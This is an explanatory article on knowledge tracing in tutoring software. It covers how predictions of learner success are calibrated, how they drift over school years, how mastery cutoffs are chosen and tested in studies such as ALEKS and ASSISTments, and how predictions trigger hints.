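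Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25, but 0.50 doesn't change. This suits a model whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low. It wouldn't help much with GPT-4.1's chemistry predictions, which were simply too high.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a step function that can rise or stay level but never fall. Suppose learners were right 70% of the time when a model predicted 0.70 but only 64% of the time when it predicted 0.80. Because the higher prediction has the lower success rate, isotonic regression merges the two groups and, if they are equally large, predicts 0.67 for both. This flexibility requires more data, because a step function fitted to few answers will follow random variation in them.

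None of these methods can improve the AUC much, because it depends only on whether right answers get higher predictions than wrong ones. A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the predictions and any ties between them, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. Temperature scaling is such a function, and so is Platt scaling when *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can change the AUC a little because its flat steps create ties.

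In *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026) found that Platt and temperature scaling left the average AUC unchanged to four decimal places on four datasets, and that isotonic regression changed it by at most 0.0002.

Rescaling could therefore rescue Model A, which only needs its predictions stretched apart, but it couldn't correct Model B's two badly ranked learners.

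A rescaling also depends on the learners used to fit it. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models that flag university students at risk in a course. After Platt scaling, the predicted risks stayed close to the observed rates when the researchers moved a model to another course at the same university. At a second university, where far fewer students were at risk, the models still overestimated the risk after scaling. These models don't trace knowledge, but a tutor's probabilities could be wrong in the same way if they were rescaled in one school district and used in another.

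### Correcting one item at a time

Rescaling treats all predictions of 0.75 alike, so it can't separate an item that learners get right 90% of the time from one they get right 60% of the time. Yan and colleagues fixed this by giving each item its own correction. Such errors arise partly because many models, including the usual versions of DKT and SAKT, work with skills instead of items. Items can also become easier or harder after developers have trained and frozen a model.

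The method compares the model's predictions for an item with later answers to that item:

correction = Σ(result − p) / (1/V + Σp(1 − p))

A correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. V is the prior variance, which is how much the errors are likely to differ between items, as judged before anyone looks at the answers. The method adds the correction to the log-odds of every prediction for that item.

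Suppose a model predicts 0.70 for each of 20 learners and only eight get the item right. The expected number is 14, so the numerator is 8 − 14 = −6. With V = 1, the denominator is 1 + 20 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 5.2, and the correction is −1.15. This lowers the prediction's log-odds from 0.85 to −0.31, so the new prediction is about 0.42.

The 1/V in the formula shrinks the correction towards zero when there are few answers, and an item with no new answers gets no correction. If only five learners had tried the item and two had been right, also 40%, the prediction would have fallen to 0.53.

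The formula takes a single step towards the best correction, and it can overshoot. With 80 right answers out of 200, it would give 0.37, although learners were right 40% of the time. Repeating the step until the result settles gives 0.41, or 0.45 with 20 answers. In Yan and colleagues' tests, repeating the step changed the AUC by at most 0.07 percentage points. Their method also ends with a form of Platt scaling across all items, which corrects some of the remaining error.

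A correction keeps learners in the same order on a given item but changes how that item's predictions rank against those for other items, so the overall AUC can rise.

Yan and colleagues tested this on AKT, DKT, SAKT, DKVMN and LPKT, a network that models the learning process in more detail. They trained each model three times per dataset, fitted the corrections on later answers and tested on answers later still. The results are averages over the five models:

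| Dataset | Median answers per item | AUC with Platt | AUC with item corrections | Log loss with Platt | Log loss with item corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 2005–2009 | 1 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.338 | 0.326 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 3 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 48 | 0.681 | 0.718 | 0.613 | 0.593 |
| Eedi | 54 | 0.719 | 0.758 | 0.578 | 0.552 |

AUC rose by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, a large gain for a calculation that takes under two seconds on about 190,000 answers. SAKT gained as much as 6.2 points on one dataset. AKT, which already adjusts for each item's difficulty, lost 0.19 points on Eedi. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern outside education. Corrections for each route improved predictions of flight delays, while corrections for each film did not help models that already had film-specific terms.

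Shrinkage mattered most for items with few answers. On ASSISTments 2009, a simpler correction that skipped items with too little data gained only 0.02 points, compared with 2.84 for the full method. Using unshrunk averages for each item and period lowered the AUC by 1.29 points and worsened the log loss from 0.628 for the uncorrected models to 0.770.

However, the corrections usually give a higher ECE than Platt scaling alone. It rose from 0.012 to 0.017 on ASSISTments 2017 and from 0.050 to 0.076 on ASSISTments 2009. Yan and colleagues give priority to log loss, a proper scoring rule. That is reasonable for ASSISTments 2017, where log loss clearly improved. On ASSISTments 2009, both log loss and ECE got worse, so the corrections improved the ranking but made the probabilities less accurate. That might be acceptable for a tutor that only needs to order items by difficulty, but probably not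 for one that compares each prediction with a fixed cutoff.

### When a model gets old

Most tests of student models split learners at random, so the training and test answers come from the same years. As Padi and colleagues point out, this shows how well a model works for new learners from those years, but not for next year's learners.

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, tested models across five school years, from 2019–20 to 2023–24, on data from ASSISTments. For each year they drew ten samples of 50,000 completed assignments. They trained models on each sample, then tested them on other samples from the same year and from every later year. They summarized the decline with straight lines:

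| Model | AUC in the training year | AUC lost per year | Log loss added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKT, using items | 0.921 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| SAKT, using skills | 0.879 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| DKT | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| PFA | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

At these rates, Bayesian knowledge tracing would overtake the item version of SAKT after about two years. Lee and colleagues suggest that a simpler model may be the better choice if nobody plans to retrain it.

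There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Lee and colleagues put the four-year loss for Bayesian knowledge tracing at about 0.03 in one place, but elsewhere write that every model lost at least 0.05. Bayesian knowledge tracing also beat DKT by 0.10, although it does worse in most comparisons. Because the researchers sampled assignments instead of learners, the same learner could appear in both the training and test data for a year, which may have inflated the first-year scores.

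The study also doesn't establish the cause. Concept drift, in the strict sense, means that learners with the same history now have a different chance of answering correctly. The scores could also fall because different learners or schools are using the software. The ASSISTments data included 437,500 learners in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24. Lee and Heffernan acknowledge in *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* that their method can reveal drift only after someone has trained a model, and that it gives little insight into why drift happens.

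The share of right answers in the data fell every year, from 73% in 2019–20 to 66% in 2023–24. A model whose average prediction stayed at 73% would have overestimated the last group's share by seven percentage points, even if it ranked their answers as well as before. Refitting Platt scaling each year would correct that average.

Drift in a single item is much harder to detect. The median item in Yan and colleagues' ASSISTments 2017 data had 48 answers, or about five in each of ten periods. With so few, an item's success rate would have to rise from 50% to more than 92% between neighbouring periods before a standard statistical test could distinguish the change from chance. With only two long periods, the rate would still have to rise from 50% to about 75%.

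Yan and colleagues observed a typical change equivalent to a move from 50% to 60%, much of it noise. When they let each item's correction change over time, AUC was lower than with fixed corrections for all five models on all four datasets. They estimate that tracking a moderate drift would take around 100,000 answers per item. For most items, then, a developer can estimate that the model is wrong without being able to tell when it became wrong.

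### Errors that the average hides

Errors can cancel across a learner's answers as well as across items. Jiang and colleagues simulated two kinds of learner who both got about half their answers right. For the first kind, each answer was a coin toss. For the second, each answer had a 95% chance of matching the one before, so right and wrong answers came in long runs. A model that always predicted 0.50 would be almost perfectly calibrated on both, even though the second kind's true chance of answering correctly was 95% after a right answer and 5% after a wrong one. A method that used recent answers correctly predicted 94.5% of the second kind's answers and only 50.1% of the first kind's.

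Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing makes the same prediction for every learner's first attempt at a given skill, so the prediction can be well calibrated without distinguishing learners who need help from those who don't. The software could withhold its prediction until the learner has given a few answers.

These early attempts account for much of the neural networks' overall lead in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. By the third attempt, DKT's advantage in AUC over Bayesian knowledge tracing had shrunk to 0.03. An earlier study found the same pattern in ASSISTments data from 2009, when practice ended after three right answers in a row. In the newer data, many problem sets had no such rule and learners averaged 26 problems per skill, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on when practice stops.

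The type of problem also made a difference:

| Problem type | Share right | Bayesian knowledge tracing AUC | DKT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 59% | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 69% | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| Multiple choice, select all | 47% | 0.656 | 0.709 |
| Put in order | 34% | 0.568 | 0.593 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that guessing may make multiple-choice answers harder to predict. They didn't measure calibration, but the success rates for the four problem types suggest that it could differ by type. A model given the skill but not the problem type could predict about 60% for all four and be right on average. It would then underestimate the success rate by 9 percentage points on single-answer multiple choice and overestimate it by 13 points on select-all problems and 26 points on ordering problems. The actual errors would depend on which learners and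 skills each type involved.

Jiang and colleagues looked for errors by sorting answers by how uncertain a simple reference method was. The method used the current item and at most five earlier answers. Where its predictions were closest to 50%, its ECE was 0.010 on Eedi but 0.176 on Algebra. A neural network's correction reduced the Algebra figure to 0.026. The reference method starts near 50% when it has no similar data, so many of the Algebra errors may come from unfamiliar items and short histories.

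Developers can draw a separate reliability curve for first attempts, for each problem type, or for groups such as boys and girls. But every split leaves fewer answers in each bin. The ordering problems in Zhang and colleagues' data had 1,895 answers, from four problems. If those answers were divided into ten equal bins, the predicted and actual success rates in each bin would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

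## Deciding when a learner has practised enough

Corbett and Anderson set the mastery threshold at a probability of 0.95, and many tutors still use that figure. If the threshold is too low, Ana leaves two-step equations before she can solve them (under-practice) and then meets harder problems that depend on them. If it is too high, she keeps solving equations she has already mastered (over-practice) and has less time for everything else.

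### The costs behind a cutoff

Suppose that advancing an unready learner costs *k* and holding back a ready one costs *m*, measured in something like minutes of lost learning. The two correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that Ana is ready, advancing her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k* and holding her back has an expected cost of *pm*. Advancing is at least as good when (1 − *p*)*k* ≤ *pm*, which rearranges to:

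*p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + *m*)

If advancing a learner too early and holding one back too long are equally bad, the cutoff should be 0.50. A cutoff of 0.80 makes sense if advancing too early is four times as bad, 0.95 if it is 19 times as bad, and 0.98 if it is 49 times as bad. A developer who uses 0.95 out of habit is treating advancing too early as 19 times as bad, perhaps without having considered it.

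The rule works only if the stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose the tutor gives each of 100 learners a 0.95 probability of being ready, advancing an unready learner loses 19 minutes (*k*), and holding back a ready one loses 1 minute (*m*). If 95 are ready, advancing everyone loses 5 × 19 = 95 minutes, the same as holding everyone back. If only 80 are ready, advancing everyone loses 20 × 19 = 380 minutes, while holding everyone back loses 80. The tutor then advances four times as many unready learners as its designer intended. Nobody can see this happen, so the first sign may be poor results on the next topic.

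The rule also assumes that an unready learner will learn the skill if she is held back. But with the learning rate of 0.10 from Ben's example, one more item has only a one in ten chance of teaching it to her. Suppose an item takes every learner a minute, and the tutor can either advance Ana now or give her one more item and then advance her. The extra item is worth it only if (1 − *p*) × 0.10 × 19 is more than 1, so *p* must be below 0.47. The best cutoff is higher than that, because her next answer would also help the tutor decide whether to continue. But a sensible threshold still depends on how well the practice teaches, which the simple formula leaves out.

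### Why a cutoff can't move between models

In Bayesian knowledge tracing with a slip rate of 0.10, the predicted probability of a correct answer can never exceed 0.90, so a tutor that required 0.95 before ending practice would never end it for any learner.

Converting a mastery cutoff of 0.95 into a cutoff on predicted correctness is easy for one skill. With Ben's slip and guess rates, it becomes 0.865. But on a skill with a slip rate of 0.03, it becomes 0.93, so no single cutoff on predicted correctness matches 0.95 mastery for both skills. A neural network such as DKT has no slip and guess rates to use in the conversion.

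Researchers can also confuse the probability that a learner has mastered a skill with the probability that they will answer correctly. In *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) count practice as excessive once a learner's predicted error rate on a skill is below 0.05. They describe this as matching the criterion in Lynnette, an equation-solving tutor that requires a mastery probability of 0.95. However, with Lynnette's default slip rate of 0.10, the predicted error rate under Bayesian knowledge tracing never falls below 0.10, so the two criteria are not equivalent.

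Some models may be unsuitable at any cutoff. Zhang and MacLellan (2021), in *Going Online*, ran DKT on simulated students and found a limitation that kept it from supporting mastery learning on multi-step problems.

### The same cutoff on six models

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They applied 12 cutoffs, from 0.50 to 0.99, to six models: Bayesian knowledge tracing, PFA, DKT, SAKT, AKT and SAINT (another attention-based network). They used four public datasets, ASSISTments 2009, EdNet, Junyi Academy and DBE-KT22, the last of which comes from a university database course in Australia.

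For each learner and skill, the researchers found the first point at which the model's output reached the cutoff. For Bayesian knowledge tracing that output was the mastery probability, and for the others it was predicted correctness. This table gives the share of learner-skill sequences that ever reached 0.80:

| Model | ASSISTments 2009 | EdNet | DBE-KT22 | Junyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 88.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 98.6% |
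| PFA | 33.2% | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| DKT | 11.3% | Under 1% | 100% | 4.7% |
| SAKT | 11.4% | 2.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| AKT | 12.7% | Under 1% | 100% | 4.8% |
| SAINT | 6.9% | 0.3% | 100% | 6.1% |

On ASSISTments, a school that replaced Bayesian knowledge tracing with DKT and kept the cutoff at 0.80 would advance one sequence in nine instead of about eight in nine.

Smoothing might explain part of the gap. To stop single answers from triggering advancement, Meng and colleagues averaged each network's latest prediction with its earlier ones, giving the latest a weight of 0.3. If the average is 0.60 and the network starts predicting 0.90, the average takes four more items to pass 0.80. But smoothing can't explain the whole gap, because they didn't smooth PFA and it still advanced far fewer sequences than Bayesian knowledge tracing on ASSISTments.

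The DBE-KT22 column is harder to explain. Meng and colleagues point to the dataset's small number of skills (13) and high success rate (71.8%). Junyi's success rate was almost as high, at 69.8%, yet the networks advanced only about 5% of its sequences. The number of skills may matter more, or the datasets may differ in some other way.

The Bayesian model in this comparison also seems to have been weak. Its AUC was 0.567 on ASSISTments and 0.508 on Junyi, barely better than chance. At a cutoff of 0.80, the ASSISTments sequences that advanced did so after an average of 1.4 answers. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 changed learners' later success rate by at most half a percentage point on any dataset. Meng and colleagues describe the model as relatively insensitive to the cutoff, but a better-fitted version might respond more. The general point still holds, because PFA and the networks also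 disagreed with each other at the same cutoff.

### Who is left after a stricter cutoff

Meng and colleagues judged each cutoff by up to five answers that each learner gave after crossing it. With DKT on ASSISTments, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the share of correct answers by 13.1 percentage points. That share can rise even if nobody learns anything, so the increase doesn't show that the extra practice helped.

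Suppose 80 learners pass a low cutoff. Twenty of them are strong and get 90% of the following items right, and the other 60 get 60% right, so the average is 67.5%. If a higher cutoff lets only the strong learners through, the average rises to 90%, even though no learner knows more than before and 60 of them are now held back. This selection problem affects any comparison that follows only the learners who advance.

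Meng and colleagues also divided learners into quarters by their past accuracy. In the most unequal case, sequences from the strongest quarter advanced 3.26 times as often as those from the weakest. A mastery rule should produce some difference, because stronger learners are more likely to know the skill, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many of the weaker learners were ready and had to wait. A stricter cutoff didn't reliably narrow the gap in later success between the quarters. Where it seemed to, this was partly because fewer weak learners remained in the comparison. At cutoffs of 0.90 and above, fewer than 30 learners advanced in 57% of the configurations.

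The researchers propose two limits for choosing a cutoff. One requires that at least 25%, 40% or 50% of sequences from the weakest quarter of learners advance. The other requires that the strongest quarter advance no more than 1.5 or 2 times as often as the weakest. In 81% of the cases they tested, at least one of the 12 cutoffs met the limits. These limits would rule out a cutoff that stops most weak learners from advancing. However, a tutor that advanced everybody immediately would meet both, so they are useful only with a measure of whether learners were ready.

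For that trade-off, Meng and colleagues scored each cutoff with a formula:

score = later success rate − *a* × practice needed − *c* × share who never advance

The weights *a* and *c* express how much a school minds extra practice and blocked learners, and the researchers tried 30 combinations. In half of them, the average best cutoffs for the neural networks and for Bayesian knowledge tracing differed by more than 0.10. In nine combinations, where blocked learners and extra practice counted heavily, both kinds of model did best at 0.50, the lowest cutoff tested. Applying the guardrails typically lowered the score by 0.072, equivalent to losing about 7 percentage points of later success. All these scores have the same selection problem, because the later success rate covers only learners who advanced.

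### A randomised test in ALEKS

Assigning thresholds at random avoids the selection problem. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues did this in ALEKS, the McGraw Hill program they work on. ALEKS mainly teaches mathematics and chemistry and has more than seven million users.

ALEKS keeps a score for each topic, starting at 0. A right answer adds 1 point, or 2 if it directly follows another right answer. A wrong answer generally subtracts 1, though the score can't go below 0. The learner normally needs 5 points if an initial test suggests that she doesn't know the topic, and 3 if the test is inconclusive. Three right answers in a row therefore earn the 5 points (1 + 2 + 2), and two in a row earn the 3.

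From April 2023 to November 2024, the software overrode this rule for a tenth of the topics that learners started, requiring 5 points for half of them and 3 for the other half. The experiment included almost 33 million topic attempts. To measure memory, the researchers used later progress tests, each of which includes one randomly chosen question that doesn't affect the result. About 1.4 million of these questions covered topics from the experiment that the learner had mastered.

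| | 5 points required | 3 points required |
|---|---|---|
| Topics mastered | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Average time per topic | 6.6 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Later success, first action was a right answer | 68% | 67% |
| Later success, first action was a wrong answer | 58% | 55% |
| Later success, first action was opening the explanation | 56% | 53% |

The higher threshold improved retention by just under 3 percentage points in the first week and by between 1 and 2 points after six weeks. The gain was largest when learners had started with a wrong answer or by opening the explanation. In those cases it was more than 4 points at first, then shrank. When learners had started with a right answer, the gain stayed below 2 points throughout.

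Even these small gains may be overstated. Matayoshi and colleagues point out that the memory test includes only mastered topics, and slightly fewer learners master a topic under the higher threshold, so a small selection effect remains. About 2.5% of the learners who reached 3 points would not have reached 5. If they later answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with about 61% for the whole group, leaving them out would by itself raise the average by 0.8 percentage points.

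One can avoid this by multiplying the share of topics mastered by the share remembered. Out of every 100 topics started, learners mastered and later remembered about 50 under either threshold. The figure is rough because learners can return to unfinished topics and the later questions didn't cover every topic. But the stricter rule took 29% more time, with little apparent benefit. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest reserving it for topics that learners tend to forget.

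The experiment compared two moderate requirements, so it can't show that thresholds are unimportant. A tutor that advanced everyone after a single right answer might do much worse.

### The case for 0.98

Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, reach a different conclusion from data on Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp and has users in seven African countries. Each Rori lesson covers one skill and has ten practice questions. The researchers used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate 543 learners' mastery at the end of each lesson and compared it with their results on the next:

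| Mastery probability after one lesson | Right answers in the next lesson |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 53% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 69% |
| 0.98 or more | 83% |

They suggest that 0.98 may be a better threshold than 0.95, and that much of what other researchers call over-practice may be useful.

But the 14-point gap between the last two rows shrinks to 4.1 points once the analysis accounts for differences between learners and between problems. Most of the gap therefore reflects which learners reached 0.98 and which problems they went on to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference could also reflect differences between learners, since those who do very well in one lesson may have qualities that help them in the next.

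Rori had no mastery rule, and the analysis included only lessons in which a learner attempted at least eight of the ten questions, so nobody in the data stopped practising on reaching 0.95. The learners in the 0.95 to 0.98 row were still in that range after eight to ten questions, perhaps because they had caught on late or had just made a mistake. They do not represent well the learners whom a tutor releases as soon as they reach 0.95.

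The practical difference between the two cutoffs may also be small. With the parameters from Ben's example, a single right answer raises the mastery probability from 0.95 to 0.99. Moving the threshold to 0.98 would therefore require at most one more right answer from a learner, plus some extra work if she slips. A stricter rule achieved little in ALEKS, so it would take a randomised trial to justify expecting a large gain from the higher threshold.

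### Counting right answers in a row

Many tutoring programs end practice after a fixed number of right answers in a row instead of using probabilities. ASSISTments requires three. The rule is easy to explain to a learner, who always knows how close she is to finishing, but it seems crude, because one typing mistake resets her count to zero.

Doroudi has proved that such rules are optimal under particular hidden models of learning, meaning that they give no more practice than it takes for the model's estimated probability of mastery to reach a threshold such as 95%. For rules that require a number of right answers in a row, the hidden model is Bayesian knowledge tracing with a slip rate of zero, which assumes that learners who know a skill never slip. Under that assumption, a wrong answer proves that the learner didn't know the skill when she gave it, so the estimate of her knowledge depends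 only on how many right answers she has given since her latest mistake.

With Ben's parameters but no slips, a wrong answer lowers the mastery probability to 0, and the learning step then raises it to 0.10. One right answer brings it to 0.42, a second to 0.81 and a third to 0.96. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore let a learner move on at the same point as a rule of three right answers in a row. With a different guess or learning rate, the threshold might instead match a rule of two or five in a row.

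Doroudi also proved a similar result for a simplified version of the ALEKS points system. Here the hidden model makes no assumption about how or when learning happens. The rule is designed to detect a sudden rise in the chance of a right answer, using a method factories use to detect changes in a production line. A right answer adds to a running score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and the score never falls below zero. Since the model doesn't describe learning, the score gives no probability of mastery. A designer can instead set the target score so that 95% of learners who still don't know the skill would get at least a chosen number of items before the rule released them.

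These proofs show the rules' assumptions, one of which, that a learner who knows a skill never slips, is plainly false for most learners. If Ana knows a skill but slips 10% of the time, she needs an average of 3.7 items to get three right in a row, which is tolerable, and 6.9 to get five. If she slips 30% of the time, getting five in a row takes an average of 16.5 items. Guessing can cause the opposite error, ending practice too early. On true-or-false questions, a learner who knows nothing has a one-in-eight chance of getting the first three right, and needs an average of only 14 items to get three in a row.

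In *Defining Mastery*, Kelly, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned learners on ASSISTments to practise until they had either three or five correct answers in a row. They then gave the learners a transfer question, which requires using the skill in a new way. They also applied a Bayesian threshold of 0.95 to both groups' answers.

| Rule | Met the rule | Of these, right on the transfer question |
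|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 33 of 37 | 17 (52%) |
| Five in a row | 23 of 37 | 16 (70%) |
| Mastery probability above 0.95 | 60 of 74 | 31 (52%) |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that requiring five correct answers in a row detects mastery more accurately, but with so few learners, the difference between 52% and 70% could easily be chance. There is also little sign that the stricter rule taught anyone more. Counting learners who never met their rule, 19 of 37 in the stricter group got the transfer question right, compared with 17 of 37 in the other. The stricter rule seems mainly to have been better at distinguishing learners who had mastered the skill from those who hadn't. That is useful for a teacher's report but doesn't by itself justify the extra practice.

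About half of the learners whom the Bayesian model placed above 0.95 failed the transfer question. The model may still have been right about the skill as defined, since applying a skill in a new setting may require something more.

### Practice after mastery

A threshold can also fail because the tutor has no suitable problem to offer. In equation solving, nearly every problem ends with the same few steps, so Ana has to keep dividing both sides by a number for as long as she is learning anything else. Xia and colleagues counted the steps that 164 middle-school learners completed, and how many came after the learner had mastered the skill by the researchers' definition:

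| Skill | Learners who mastered it | Average steps per learner | Average steps after mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying a division | 79.3% | 18.3 | 9.8 |
| Simple division | 79.3% | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| Complex division | 26.8% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Combining variable terms | 6.7% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

More than half the practice on the first two skills came after mastery, while most learners had hardly any practice on the last skill. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the problems combine the skills in the wrong proportions.

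Xia and colleagues propose ending a problem early once the learner has mastered every step that remains. If Ana has reduced 2 + 3x = 20 to 3x = 18 and has mastered division, the tutor moves her to the next problem. The tutor doesn't skip mastered steps in the middle of a problem, because combining two skills can be harder than using each one alone. In a simulation with 10,000 learners and Lynnette's usual way of choosing problems, ending problems early cut over-practice by 35.7% and left under-practice about the same. Real learners might find this tiring, since the easy steps it removes may also have given them a rest.

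There is less evidence from real learners, but it supports the same conclusion. Matayoshi and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Cen, Koedinger and Junker that compared a tutor using hand-picked parameters with one tuned to reduce over-practice. Learners with the tuned version spent less time and scored slightly lower on a test two weeks later, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

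Over-practice can also depend on the learner's choices. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, simulated tutors that let learners choose which skill to practise next. Cautious learners, who always chose the skill where a bad result would lower the tutor's estimate least, over-practised the most. Limiting the available skills or problems reduced their over-practice but made little difference to learners who already chose efficiently.

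### Practice without mastery

Some learners never reach the threshold, a problem researchers call wheel-spinning. Beck and Gong defined it in 2013 as having ten practice opportunities on a skill without mastering it. Wan and Beck report in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* that this definition covered 31% of learner-skill pairs in a Cognitive Tutor for algebra and 38% in ASSISTments.

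Any rule that ends practice only when a learner is judged to have mastered the skill works badly for these learners. If Ana can't learn two-step equations from the practice on offer, more of it wastes her time, however low her estimate. She may even satisfy the rule without having learned the skill, since a learner who guesses for long enough will eventually get three right in a row.

Wan and Beck suspected that many stuck learners lacked earlier skills. In ASSISTments data from 2010–11, learners in the lowest of five bands of prerequisite knowledge got stuck 50% of the time, compared with 10% for those in the highest band. This gap is a reason to send a stuck learner back to an earlier topic, but reviewing one topic may help less than the gap implies. Performance on two randomly chosen skills predicted who would get stuck about as well as prerequisite knowledge did, so weak prerequisite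 knowledge may partly be a sign of general difficulty with mathematics.

The limit of ten is also arbitrary. Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018) object in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders* that some difficult skills may need more practice, and that a learner can appear to reach mastery by copying a classmate's answers. In their ASSISTments data from 2014–15, the median learner saw 11 problems in a problem set, so going past ten was ordinary. They used a delayed test as well as the in-a-row rule to separate persistence that led to learning from persistence that didn't. One group of stuck learners repeatedly opened the last hint, which gives the answer, but asked for no help on at least one other problem. Another group left only short gaps between problems on the same skill.

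Estimates of how common wheel-spinning is vary widely with the data and the definition. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) labels learners as wheel-spinning if they make more than ten attempts at a skill without three right answers in a row, among other criteria. Samples from ASSISTments 2012 and Eedi contained no wheel-spinning sessions. However, the sessions may have been too short for anyone to exceed ten attempts, so the zero count is weak evidence that no learners were stuck.

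A tutor can also end practice when a learner is stuck. In ALEKS, five wrong answers in a row end the attempt, and the software suggests another topic. This happened in just over 2% of attempts in the threshold experiment. *Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018) describes a more general stopping rule for any model that produces probabilities. The rule ends practice on mastered skills and also identifies most of the learners who are stuck.

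The older Cognitive Tutor also used a cruder rule, which moved a learner on when she ran out of problems in a section, even if she hadn't mastered it. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) examined logs from 18 high schools that used the tutor's algebra course during a large trial. In the first year, 85% of sections ended in mastery and 13% ended because the problems ran out, compared with 81% and 15% in the second year. Teachers could also move learners on themselves, which ended 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second. Israni and colleagues estimate that moving learners on this way probably lowered scores on the final test, but the effect varied widely between classrooms, and teachers didn't choose those learners at random.

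Moving a stuck learner forward is different from certifying that she has learned the skill, and logs and reports to teachers should distinguish the two. If the software records both as "completed", it starts the next topic as though she had learned the skill, and the teacher loses the clearest sign that the learner needs help from a person.

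## Choosing hints and feedback from a prediction

When a learner is stuck, a tutoring program can use its estimate of what the learner knows to choose whether to show a hint and which one. Newer programs can also use the estimate to adjust the hint's wording. Too little help wastes time and frustrates learners, while too much can leave them with a shallow grasp of the material, a tradeoff researchers call the assistance dilemma.

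Software uses estimates to choose help in four main ways:

| Method | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Chance that the learner's next step will go badly | Act if the chance passes a cutoff | A hint she didn't request |
| Expected utility | Chance of each outcome after each possible action, and a value for each outcome | Take the action with the highest average value | A hint, an explanation or nothing |
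| Bandit | Earlier learners' results after each hint | Use the hint with the best average result | One of several prewritten hints |
| Trained language model | Predicted correctness after each of several draft replies | Train the model towards the higher-scoring drafts | A newly written reply |

### Predicted failure and the benefit of a hint

The chance that a learner will fail is not the amount by which a hint would change that chance. Suppose three learners are about to solve 2 + 3x = 20, and the tutor can remind them to subtract the 2 first. The numbers are invented:

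| Learner | Chance of a right answer without the hint | Chance with the hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Carla | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Ana is the most likely to fail, but the reminder barely helps her because she doesn't know how to subtract a number from both sides. Ben knows how and only needs the reminder. A tutor that gave the reminder to anyone with a predicted correctness below 0.40 would give it to Ana and not to Ben, who would gain six times as much from it. Ana needs a different kind of help, such as a worked example.

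To estimate the gain, a developer needs data on learners who received the hint, but logs of ordinary use can be misleading. If learners like Ana ask for the hint and learners like Carla don't, the log will show 25% right answers with the hint and 90% without it, which makes the hint look harmful. Giving the hint at random avoids this problem, because the learners in the two groups then differ only by chance.

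A hint that gives away the answer raises the chance that the next answer will be right to almost 1, so even a large gain in that chance may not mean that the learner has learned anything.

### Hints triggered by a prediction

Deep Thought, a tutor at North Carolina State University, teaches students to write proofs in formal logic. A student starts from a few given statements and applies rules until the conclusion follows. Most problems have many correct proofs, so marking each step right or wrong doesn't show whether the student is getting closer to the conclusion. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) therefore predicts unproductive steps instead of wrong answers.

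They first gave every position in a proof a value, using the work of 796 earlier students:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

R(s) is the reward for reaching position *s*. A finished proof earns 100 if it is as short as possible and 80 if it is of median length, and every step carries a small penalty. The sum is the average value of the positions that students reached next, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A step is efficient if it leaves the proof in a position worth at least as much as the starting position.

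A student counts as needing help if she takes a slow, inefficient step or a second quick, inefficient step in a row. "Slow" means slower than three quarters of earlier students' steps on that problem. A single quick, inefficient step counts as a reasonable guess, and an efficient step never counts as needing help, however long it takes. About a quarter of all steps met the definition of needing help.

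The predictor, a large set of decision trees, estimates before each step whether the student will need help. Maniktala and colleagues tuned it to miss few of the steps where students needed help, and in testing it caught about 90% of them. Its AUC was 0.83 when an earlier student had reached the same position, but only 0.62 when none had, so it raised many false alarms on unfamiliar proofs. When it predicts that the student will need help, the tutor shows a statement she could derive next. She still has to work out which rule and which earlier statements lead to it.

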